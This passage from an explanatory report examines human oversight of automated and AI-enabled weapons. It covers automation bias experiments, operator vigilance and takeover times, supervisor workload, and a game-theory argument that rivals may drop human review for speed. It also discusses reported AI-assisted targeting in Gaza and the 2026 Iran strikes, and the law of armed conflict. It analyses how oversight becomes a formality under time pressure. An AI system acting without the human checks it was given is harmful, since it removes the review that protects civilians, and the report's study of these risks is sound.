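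Operators also lose the practice that would prepare them for these moments. They learn much more about how a process responds by controlling it by hand than by watching a screen. The first supervisors of an automated system may cope well because they used to do the job themselves, but their successors lack that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

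A 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues supports part of this argument. They tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator while varying how much automation was available. The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly intact. Many had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. A supervisor needs these skills most, because someone who takes over from a machine must understand the problem before choosing what to do.

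### Taking back control

Most measurements of how long it takes to resume control come from drivers in simulators. A 2019 review of 129 studies by Bo Zhang and colleagues found average takeover times from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds, with an overall average of a little under three. Urgency explains some of the variation. In a 2017 study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers who faced no danger took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, and between 3.2 and 28 seconds when they had been reading.

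These times measure only how long drivers took to begin steering or braking, and driving well takes longer. In a 2014 study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after a takeover to steer steadily. The evidence Viteznik reviewed showed that drivers also need several seconds to understand the road.

Pilots often have more time than drivers but also more to understand. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot took the controls within seconds, but French investigators found that the crew never identified the stall that followed, in which the wings no longer produced enough lift. The captain, who had been on a rest break, returned about a minute and a half into the emergency and could not work out in time what was happening. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half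 minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

A weapon's supervisor can use up the decision window while regaining an understanding of the situation. In the earlier example of a missile approaching a ship, the duty officer had five seconds to spare. An officer who first needed seven seconds to make sense of the display would be two seconds late. The safety pilots in the X-62A had an easier task in this respect, because they were aboard the aircraft and waiting for the AI agent to go wrong.

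### Following the machine's advice

Even an alert supervisor may fail to question the machine. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe two common forms of automation bias. A person makes an error of omission when they do nothing because the machine raised no alarm, and an error of commission when they follow the machine's wrong advice. The experiments below measure errors of commission.

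Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The participants were members of the public, not trained operators. They had seven or ten seconds to identify each partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

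People with some familiarity with AI changed their answers after AI advice an estimated 29% of the time, compared with 19% for the least familiar and 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because many participants had little reason to trust their own judgment. In five practice rounds with no time limit, participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers, barely better than guessing.

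Future army officers did better than the public on the same test. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. The totals used for these rates appear to include trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as practice scores, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

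This is encouraging, but it does not show that military training made the difference. The cadets knew more about AI, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. They were also students with no experience of operating such a system. The study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably includes many cases in which a person had already given the same answer as the AI and had nothing to change. The 516 trials counted for cadets are roughly all the easier rounds in which they received AI advice. The 45% may therefore not mean that distrust was a bigger problem than overreliance.

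Experiments in medicine have tested professionals on their own kind of work. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals, more than half with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They worked alone at first, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Each time, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

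In 7% of the AI-aided judgments, a participant who had been on the correct side of a clinical threshold moved to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also lay. This happened in 19 of 280 judgments both with and without the countdown, although the countdown made participants rely more on the AI in general. In the cases that went wrong, their average error grew from 19 to 28 percentage points, but with so few cases, chance could explain that growth. Participants had no second unaided round for comparison, so some answers might also have changed without advice. Overall, the AI made their estimates more accurate, so withholding it would have caused other errors.

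Training professionals to use and evaluate AI does not reliably protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic accuracy and the others scored 85%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors did not lower scores on the three cases with unaltered advice, the drop on the other three was about twice as large.

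The doctors were free to ignore the AI, but about 70% in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. They also had more than 12 minutes per case, so extreme haste does not explain the result.

Experience in the task itself seems to give more protection, though not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. The effect was far larger than in the pathology study, perhaps partly because the radiologists saw the suggestion before forming their own view.

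### How many aircraft can one person supervise?

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system and monitors it but does not operate it directly. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes an experiment in which people supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles had significantly worse performance and situation awareness with 16 missiles at once than with 8 or 12, whether events came quickly or slowly. In air traffic control studies, performance also declined beyond 16 aircraft, even when people gave only high-level instructions.

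The similarity does not make 16 a general limit. What matters is how often each vehicle needs attention and for how long:

workload = number of aircraft × time per alert ÷ average time between alerts from one aircraft

Suppose each aircraft sends an alert every four minutes on average. The supervisor needs 10 seconds to notice the alert and find the aircraft on the display, 20 to understand the problem and 10 to respond. Each aircraft therefore takes up 40 of every 240 seconds, or one-sixth of the supervisor's time, and six aircraft take up all of it.

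If the alerts were perfectly spaced, the supervisor could just keep up with six aircraft. Real alerts sometimes arrive close together, so queues form much sooner. If they arrive at random, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average delay before the supervisor can turn to a new one:

average wait = workload × time per alert ÷ (2 × (1 − workload))

| Aircraft | Share of time occupied | Average wait |
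|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 10 s |
| 3 | 50% | 20 s |
| 4 | 67% | 40 s |
| 5 | 83% | 100 s |
| 6 | 100% | Backlog keeps growing |

If the average wait must stay below 30 seconds, the limit is three aircraft. Planners have suggested three to eight CCAs for one fighter pilot, who must also fly their own aircraft.

Fatigue lowers the number of aircraft one person can supervise. If a tired supervisor takes 60 seconds per alert instead of 40, four aircraft would take up all the available time. An enemy can also make alerts arrive together. If jamming affected four aircraft at once, even a rested supervisor would not get to the last one for two minutes.

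Better software could halve the alerts from each aircraft and so let one person supervise twice as many. But if commanders then assigned twice as many, the supervisor would be as busy as before and would know less about each aircraft.

### What helps

Shorter watches work well against boredom. When Mackworth's watchers alternated half an hour of watching the clock with half an hour of rest, they kept up their early performance. But this doubles the staff, so a post that needed three people a day would need six. Each person taking over also has to learn what is happening, as the captain of Flight 447 had to. A few minutes of overlap can solve this on a quiet night, but may be impossible during an attack.

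Training should expose operators to the machine's failures. In a 2008 laboratory study by Elin Bahner and colleagues, people who had experienced failures during training checked an automated aid more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely. Even a warning may help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports that warnings made people less likely to pick up an AI's bias. But given the results with doctors trained in AI, general lessons about AI are probably not enough. Operators need to know how their own system tends to fail, which the Army had not taught its Patriot crews.

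Operators can also keep their skills by occasionally doing the job manually. Cummings and colleagues mention switching the automation off for a set period every hour. This would be reasonable for an aircraft cruising in safe airspace but reckless for the defences of a ship under attack, so the ship's crew would have to practise in a simulator.

Staged alerts begin with a mild caution and become more insistent, giving the supervisor time to understand the problem before having to act. They work only if the machine detects trouble early, and a missile that appears six seconds from impact leaves no time for stages. People may also ignore them. In the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent alerts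 and other controls, but regulators opened a new investigation four months later.

More alerts can make matters worse. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators faced hundreds of alarms in a short time. Cummings and colleagues say the operators coped by focusing on a few wrong explanations and ignoring evidence that did not fit them.

AI advice might do less harm if people had to commit to their own answer before seeing it. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, one group saw the AI's answer only when it contradicted their own. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 84% of the time. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they rejected its correction 41% of the time, and overall they did not perform significantly differently from people who saw the advice in the usual way. The method also takes time, since people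 must reach their own judgment before getting any help.

Giving each supervisor fewer systems shortens the queue. In the example above, the average wait halves when each supervisor has three aircraft instead of four. This also raises costs, since 24 aircraft would need eight supervisors at a time instead of six, which weakens one of the main arguments for uncrewed aircraft. With only one aircraft, a supervisor would be idle five-sixths of the time and might stop paying attention. Adaptive automation is meant to avoid both extremes by doing more when the supervisor is busy and less when they are not. Cummings and colleagues give the example of increasing automation during a bombing run, when workload is highest, but that is also when human judgment is most needed in an attack.

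The most ambitious remedy is to monitor the supervisor as well as the machine. Sensors can record heart rate, breathing, brain activity and eye movements, and software can check the readings for signs of fatigue or overload. Chan and colleagues cite a study of 32 pilots in simulated combat in which such software distinguished high from low stress with about 96% accuracy. But in a simulator study of 14 experienced F-16 pilots, physiological measurements explained only 2.2% of the variation in how hard the pilots said they were working.

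Chan and colleagues conclude that nobody has validated a measure of overall readiness for pilots of the newest fighters. High accuracy in a small study may not carry over to new pilots, different aircraft or the noise and vibration of real flight. False alarms would give the supervisor more work, while missed warnings would leave an impaired person in charge.

Even if a monitor accurately detected that a weapon's supervisor was no longer fit, commanders would still have to decide what to do. A relief operator would need time to understand the situation. Suspending attacks would usually be safe for an uncrewed aircraft on patrol, but could be fatal for a ship with a missile approaching. Letting the weapon continue by itself would protect the ship, but no one would be able to notice if the computer mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile.

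## Tempo: when a rival's speed sets the time left to decide

Even a rested and attentive supervisor falls behind when decisions arrive faster than one person can make them. Suppose an officer needs ten minutes to check a proposed target, and so can check six in an hour. If 60 arrive in that hour, the officer has one minute for each and must skip most of the check, leave targets waiting or get help.

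The difficulty in this example is the number of decisions rather than reaction speed, since ten minutes is thousands of times longer than a reflex. A larger crew could not have given the Gravely more than a few seconds, but more staff would help here, because ten officers could check all 60 targets at ten minutes each. Whether they are able to do so depends on how fast the enemy acts and on what their own commanders want.

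### Boyd's loop

The usual argument that the faster side wins comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot and later an influential military theorist. Boyd described combat as a repeating cycle of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act (the OODA loop). A pilot sees an opponent begin to turn (observe), uses training and experience to work out what the turn means (orient), chooses a response (decide) and moves the controls (act). By then the opponent may be doing something else, so the cycle starts again. If one pilot completes a cycle in four seconds and the other in three, the slower pilot increasingly responds to moves that are already out of date.

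*Agile, Antifragile, Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled, Command and Control* (2021) states that, all else being equal, the side that completes each step faster will win. People often shorten this to "the shorter OODA loop always wins", which INFORMS (2010), a professional society for operations research, calls an over-simplification.

The historical evidence for the theory is weaker than its popularity suggests. Boyd developed the loop to explain air combat in the Korean War, according to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025). In 1979 the journalist James Fallows used it to explain why American F-86s had consistently shot down MiG-15s, which were supposedly better aircraft. Roger Spiller, of the US Army's staff college, questioned Boyd's analysis a few years later, according to Balloons to Drones' *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*. The Air Force long claimed about ten MiGs destroyed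 for every F-86 lost, but a 2008 RAND briefing put the ratio at 1.8 to one. Even a high ratio would not show that faster decisions caused it, because the American pilots had better gunsights and many of them had fought in the Second World War.

Boyd's use of other wars is also disputed. Robinson accuses Boyd of ignoring evidence that contradicted his theory. Brown replies in a review essay that Robinson misuses history in the same way.

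Stock exchanges and simulated dogfights are cleaner tests of how much speed matters. When every trading firm understands the same news equally well, the fastest one usually gets the trade. But in the AlphaDogfight Trials, Falco beat other agents that seemed to adjust their controls more often, partly because it flew more smoothly. Speed seems to matter most when both sides already know what to do, and less when one understands the situation better.

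Boyd's followers make a similar point. The strategist Frans Osinga, quoted in TaoSecurity's *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (2015), lists the emphasis on rapid decisions as the first misconception about the OODA loop, though he admits that Boyd often encouraged it. In *Speed versus Quickness* (2025), Spinney recalls that Boyd came to value "quickness" over raw speed because each side's loop interacts with the other's. Deciding faster does not help a commander who has misread the enemy's actions.

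The loop also leaves out delays that faster decisions cannot shorten, as the psychologist Berndt Brehmer argued. If aircraft need two hours to reach a target, a headquarters that decides in one minute instead of ten cuts the total time by 7%, from 130 minutes to 121. The headquarters might have made better use of those nine minutes by checking the target.

### Why rivals might both stop checking

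Faster software may make the human decision the slowest part of the loop. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that AI can cut the time spent observing and orienting to almost nothing, but that a force with a person at the "decide" step still moves at human speed, far slower than a rival that removed the person.

A simple game shows why this could lead both sides to drop human review. Two rival states, A and B, each choose whether a person must review their machines' attacks. The numbers are assumed scores for how well each side does, and higher is better:

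| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 1, B: 4 |
| A drops review | A: 4, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |

Whatever B does, A scores one point more by dropping review (4 instead of 3 if B keeps it, and 2 instead of 1 if B drops it), and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both drop review and score 2, although both would have scored 3 if they had kept it.

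These scores rest on the assumption that when a side drops review, it gains 1 point and its rival loses 2. The 1-point gain is what remains after subtracting the expected loss from mistakes a reviewer would have caught. For example, speed might add 2 points, while a 10% chance of a mistake that loses 10 points subtracts 1 on average.

Both sides keep review if mistakes become likely or harmful enough. With a 30% chance of the same mistake, the expected loss is 3 points, so dropping review leaves a side 1 point worse off whatever its rival does. Both also keep review if speed is worth little. If the value of speed falls to half a point and the expected loss from mistakes is still 1 point, each side loses half a point by dropping review.

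Verification helps less reliably. Suppose a side that drops review alone loses 2 points, perhaps through sanctions, if its rival finds out. With a 75% chance of discovery, its expected score falls from 4 to 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get by keeping review. But once both sides have dropped review, neither wants to restore it alone, because its score would fall from 2 to 1. An agreement could therefore last while each side trusts the other but collapse if one suspects cheating.

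Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* asserts that China and Russia have no qualms about replacing people with AI. American leaders who believed this might drop human review even if it were false. Inspections could not easily reassure them, because an air defence system can have the same hardware whether or not a person must approve each shot.

The choice is less stark than the game suggests, because a state can let a ship's gun fire by itself and still have people check every building before bombing it. The game's scores are also guesses, so a government that overestimates the value of speed will think it faces a dilemma when it does not.

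### Flash war

If both sides drop human review, their machines may respond to each other without human intervention. Some analysts fear that automated forces could then escalate a clash before leaders understand what is happening. They call this a "flash war", by analogy with the flash crash of 2010.

Suppose a drone from country A strays into country B, and B's air defences destroy it. A's software treats this as an attack and fires at the air defence battery. B's software responds by firing at A's launchers. The rules each side's software followed may have looked sensible to the commander who approved them, but neither commander could test them against the other side's secret rules.

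Scharre relates this kind of danger to tight coupling, in which one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. At Three Mile Island, the first failures and the emergency responses took 13 seconds. Operators needed eight minutes to discover that one valve was wrongly closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. National leaders might find a border clash even harder to reconstruct, because the other side would be hiding what it had done.

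Automated forces can also repeat a mistake on a large scale. Scharre argues that every weapon in a fleet could share the same fault, whereas thousands of people are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same error at once.

How quickly a clash escalates depends partly on what triggers each response. Suppose leaders need 15 minutes to find out what has happened, and the two sides' missiles take just over eight minutes to reach each other. If each side's software waits for a missile to land before it responds, only one strike will land before the leaders can act, with a second on its way. If the software responds within ten seconds of detecting a launch, the two sides could order 90 launches in the same 15 minutes. Waiting for confirmed damage makes a flash war much less likely, but the side attacked first must take a hit before it responds.

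No war is known to have started in this way, and commanders have good reasons to prevent one. They may want to threaten an enemy, bargain with it or keep a war small, all of which require forces that stop on command. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, has said that people must be confident that AI will deliver violence only where they intend it (Washington Examiner, *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military*, 2026).

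Commanders' actions are better evidence than their speeches, and in two cases the Air Force has given up speed to keep control. It barred Patriot batteries from firing without its permission after the shootdowns of 2003, and it has planned for uncrewed jets that return to base if they lose contact.

This is a persuasive reply to the fear that armed forces will automate everything because their rivals might. The reply is weaker when commanders expect to lose their weapons within minutes, because a force that waits may never get to fire. Wanting control also doesn't guarantee it. In the border example, both commanders might have wanted to avoid a war and still approved the rules that started one.

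### Approval without time to judge

A state can keep a person in the loop and still lose most of the benefit of human oversight. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) examine decision-support systems, which recommend targets or actions but formally leave the decision to a person. They argue that time pressure can turn the person's approval into a formality even when the law still requires it.

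They distinguish two sources of time pressure. The pressure is inherent when the event itself leaves little time, as with a nuclear missile that arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. It is induced when superiors press people to keep up with a machine.

Supporters of AI in nuclear warning hope that it will detect launches sooner and give leaders longer to think. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that leaders would gain time, because a false alarm could start a nuclear war and people would have to check the machine's answer. If AI saved three minutes but its opaque reasoning took five extra minutes to check, leaders would have two minutes less than before. It is uncertain, however, how much longer the checking would take. Officers already have to check alarms from existing sensors, so AI would still save time if its results were no harder to verify.

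The main example of induced scarcity is Israel's bombing of Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous sources quoted by +972 Magazine and Local Call, but the best-known figure comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military. He said in a 2023 interview that automation had increased target production from 50 a year to 100 a day. An anonymous source who used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants reported spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

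If these accounts are right, the number of targets does not by itself explain the haste. +972 reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. Checking them all at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. Five minutes is still little time to decide whether to kill someone, but checking everyone at that pace would take about 3,080 hours, which 20 people working eight hours a day could finish in less than three weeks.

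One anonymous source said staff also rushed because superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. Amoroso and colleagues add that an officer who wrongly overrules the software may take the blame, while one who follows it can blame the software. Such incentives would encourage approval even in people not prone to automation bias.

According to the reports, Lavender's error rate is about 10%, so if reviewers approved everything, about ten of every 100 approvals would be mistakes. Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the practice described in the reports violates the duty to take precautions in attack. The reports are disputed, but this does not affect Amoroso and colleagues' more general argument that a person who has no time to find an error cannot act as a safeguard against it.

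They propose that people must be able to assess whether the machine's inferences are true, carefully judge its advice and estimate the effects of acting on it. To make this possible, they recommend displays that slow users down at the most serious decisions (a weaker measure than a minimum decision time), clear responsibility at each level of command and training that encourages scepticism.

The Cipher Brief's article raises a difficulty for any such proposal. Reviewers cannot know that the machine's reasoning was right unless they repeat all of its work, which would remove most of the benefit of using it. But useful checks need not repeat the whole analysis. A reviewer can check the age of the latest image of a building without reading every intercepted message that led the software to recommend it.

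### The strikes on Iran

The US campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is better documented because officials published the number of targets. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) says Maven supported almost all the US strikes.

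Maven can replace a lot of labour. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that in 2022 a team of 20 in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work that had required 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. According to DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools could cut processes from hours or days to seconds. He also promised that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

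The table below covers the Iran campaign and the 2025 US strikes on the Houthis in Yemen. The Pentagon gave the Yemen figure on 29 April 2025. For Iran, CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) covers the early part of the campaign, and Lopez (2026), in *Epic Fury quelled for now, objectives accomplished, U.S. forces remain ready*, gives the official total. The first-day figure comes from The Washington Post, quoted in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). The last two columns show our calculations of how long reviewers could have spent on each target if 20 or 200 of them had worked eight hours a day on nothing else.

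| Campaign | Targets struck | Type of source | Time per target, 20 reviewers | Time per target, 200 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen, 45 days | More than 1,000 | Official | 7 hours | 3 days |
| Iran, first 24 hours | More than 1,000 | Press | 10 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| Iran, first 13 days | About 6,000 | Official | 21 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| Iran, 38 days | More than 13,000 | Official | 28 minutes | 4.7 hours |

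These official figures don't show how long anyone spent checking each target. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to review intelligence, but did not give a number (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). The calculation shows only that the time available for each target depends heavily on the number of reviewers. With the 2,000 people the Army once used, each target on the first day could have received 16 hours of attention.

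Even this understates the time available, because reviewers did not have to check each target on the day of the attack. According to General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were "dynamic", meaning they appeared when aircraft were already in the air. The other targets, about 70%, were not. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that standard planning for air missions takes 72 hours. For the first day, planners could have had much longer, because the United States chose when to start. Commanders may need to hit 1,000 targets at once to surprise an enemy, but their staff can spend months checking them beforehand.

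### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, a strike hit a girls' school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. The US has not officially accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon has not published its findings, so most of what is known about the causes comes from officials quoted in the press.

Those accounts describe a failure that developed over years. Intelligence files listed the site as military, but satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to US reports summarised in 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). A reviewer who looked at a recent commercial image might have found the mistake within minutes.

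According to the same reports, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir, which supplies the software, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. Staff may therefore have relied on a check that Palantir did not think it was providing.

It remains unclear how much AI contributed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, while retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision (EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Both could be true. A person who saw only the old classification could have had full legal authority to approve the strike but no way of knowing that the building was a school.

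Central Command has since tightened its procedures and begun using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). This could help, since software can compare thousands of old files with new images much faster than people can, but it would help less if staff again assumed the software had caught everything.

The US had also reduced its capacity to check for civilians. A Pentagon programme launched in 2022 called for deeper planning before attacks, including maps of where civilians were. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, a decision that had nothing to do with the limits of human attention. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), current and former officials said the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year. Nobody can test that claim directly,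 and some of those officials may have been defending their own work.

Better software does not automatically make up for less human checking. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that the early use of Maven in Somalia had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A rise in deaths after Maven's introduction does not show that Maven caused it, since the campaign may have changed in other ways. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that the biggest risk was that nobody would check the results afterwards. Without such checks, commanders cannot tell whether faster targeting has also become less accurate.

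### Imposed and chosen speed

To tell whether an enemy has imposed a fast tempo or a commander has chosen it, one can ask what would happen if people took longer to decide. A ship that waits too long to fire at a missile may sink. A mobile launcher may fire or drive away while an officer checks whether civilians are nearby, so waiting carries a real but smaller risk. A factory or headquarters will usually still be there the next day.

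Cyber defence is one of the clearest cases of a rival setting the pace. The Cipher Brief's article cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry project that tracks the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack that uses it. That time fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. If attackers need only hours, a defender who waits two days for someone to approve a repair may be too late. Skipping approval is less dangerous for a repair than for a lethal strike, because a defender can often reverse a bad repair. But an automatic repair could still shut down a hospital's computers, so the case for removing review is strongest for systems that can safely fail.

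Speed can also help people without rushing their decisions to attack. Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) that AI cut the time to send threat warnings to American cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot who learns of a missile battery 20 minutes earlier has more time to decide what to do.

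Planners could use much of the time that AI saves to check its work. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that a Navy program cut one submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. If people then spent eight hours checking the plan, the task would still take only about 5% as long as before. Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration*, a student essay, treats speed as a political choice and recommends deliberate delays for the riskiest decisions.

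Human limits play a part because a person needs minutes or hours to understand a complicated target, and no training will reduce that to a second. But unlike reaction time, this limit applies to each reviewer and not to the whole force, so commanders can ease it by adding staff, starting earlier or attacking fewer targets. Adding staff helps least when one person must make the decision, as when a president has to judge whether a nuclear attack is real. Advisers can share the fact-gathering, but the president still has to understand the result.

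The benefits of the fast tempo in Iran are also doubtful. Feldstein argues that leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Axios's sources said that by July Cooper had told the White House and the Pentagon that the target list was mostly exhausted. In November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Another week of checking buildings before the first strike would probably have made little difference to the course of the war, but it might have saved the children in Minab.

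## What rules on autonomous weapons ask of human operators

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, requires attackers to find out what they are attacking and whom they might harm, so commanders cannot lawfully skip a check just because it is slow. The law applies to every weapon, but most of its rules are written for a person who picks a target and then attacks it. Governments have debated for more than a decade what those rules require when a person only switches a weapon on and the machine picks the target.

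### Duties that take time

The duty of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. A missile or a warship is a military objective by nature, but many other objects become one only through their location, purpose or use. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, the vehicle is a lawful target only while the army is using it. An attacker therefore needs to know who is using the vehicle at the time of the attack, and earlier intelligence may be out of date.

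Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Suppose an enemy has two identical radars, one on an empty headland and one beside a block of flats. Both are military objectives, and an officer might recognise them in seconds. But to judge whether an attack on the second would be proportionate, the officer must also estimate how many people are at home, how far the blast will reach and how much destroying the radar would help.

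Precautions reduce the risk of getting these judgments wrong. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and warn civilians if circumstances permit. They must also do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out to be protected or the harm would be excessive.

Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, divides verification into four tasks in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The attacker gathers information, assesses its reliability, decides whether the law permits an attack on that kind of target, and confirms that the particular object is of that kind. An operator can know that rocket launchers are lawful targets and still mistake an ice-cream van for one. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado made a similar identification error.

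The law sets no minimum time for any of these tasks. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones, so an officer with six seconds is not at fault for omitting a check that takes a minute. But the ICRC argues that commanders cannot use the speed of their own weapon as an excuse. If they could have used a slower weapon that let a person intervene to protect civilians, the law may require them to do so. A rushed decision is therefore easier to justify when a commander is responding to an incoming missile than when the rush results from the commander's own choice of weapon.

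### Judging an attack before it happens

Nobody can fully assess an autonomous weapon's target when switching the weapon on, because it has not found the target yet. The ICRC says users must assess every strike the weapon might carry out, wherever and whenever it might do so. In its view, each time the weapon selects and engages a target is a separate attack, and all of these attacks begin at activation. If a ship's gun destroyed four missiles in an hour, the crew would have made four attacks and would have had to judge all of them when they switched the gun on.

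This is much easier when the weapon operates briefly in a small area. Suppose that a weapon hunts military vehicles, and that each hour it meets one civilian vehicle of similar shape per square kilometre:

encounters = area × duration × encounters per square kilometre per hour

Over 10 square kilometres and 10 minutes, the weapon would meet fewer than two such vehicles on average. Over 1,000 square kilometres and 10 hours, it would meet 10,000. If it misidentified one in 1,000 as a target, it would hit a civilian vehicle about once in 600 of the shorter missions and an average of ten in each longer mission.

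Sari objects that limits like these don't complete the verification. The operator can decide in advance which kinds of object are lawful targets and how closely an object must match a stored profile, but only the machine can confirm that a particular object is one of them. Israel's Harpy, for example, flies over an area looking for radar signals. It compares them with a library of enemy air defences and dives at a match, or breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. Sari argues that if the law reserved every part of verification for people, no weapon that selects its own targets could be lawful. That would go further than the ICRC, which would ban only some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest.

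Sari sees three ways to deal with duties that arise after a weapon is activated. The weapon could return the decision to a person, which takes time. It could make the assessment itself, but few people believe that current systems can weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Or it could break off any attack that might harm civilians or their property, which would make the weapon less useful.

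Sari is right that an operator switching on a weapon cannot verify a target that nobody has found yet. But the Tornado case shows the danger of relying on the machine to verify it. Sari would delegate verification only if operators could predict how the machine would do it and explain afterwards what it did. That condition is hard to meet in a war, when the enemy is trying to deceive the machine.

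### The US directive and its exemption

US policy relies on a more flexible standard. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually. According to a 2018 US government paper, the appropriate level of judgment can differ between weapons and even between functions of one weapon.

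The directive is more specific about design and testing. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area that match its commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get more input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls easily, and developers must test it again if machine learning changes how it operates. The directive also covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically, according to the text reproduced by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. It does not cover mines or cyber weapons.

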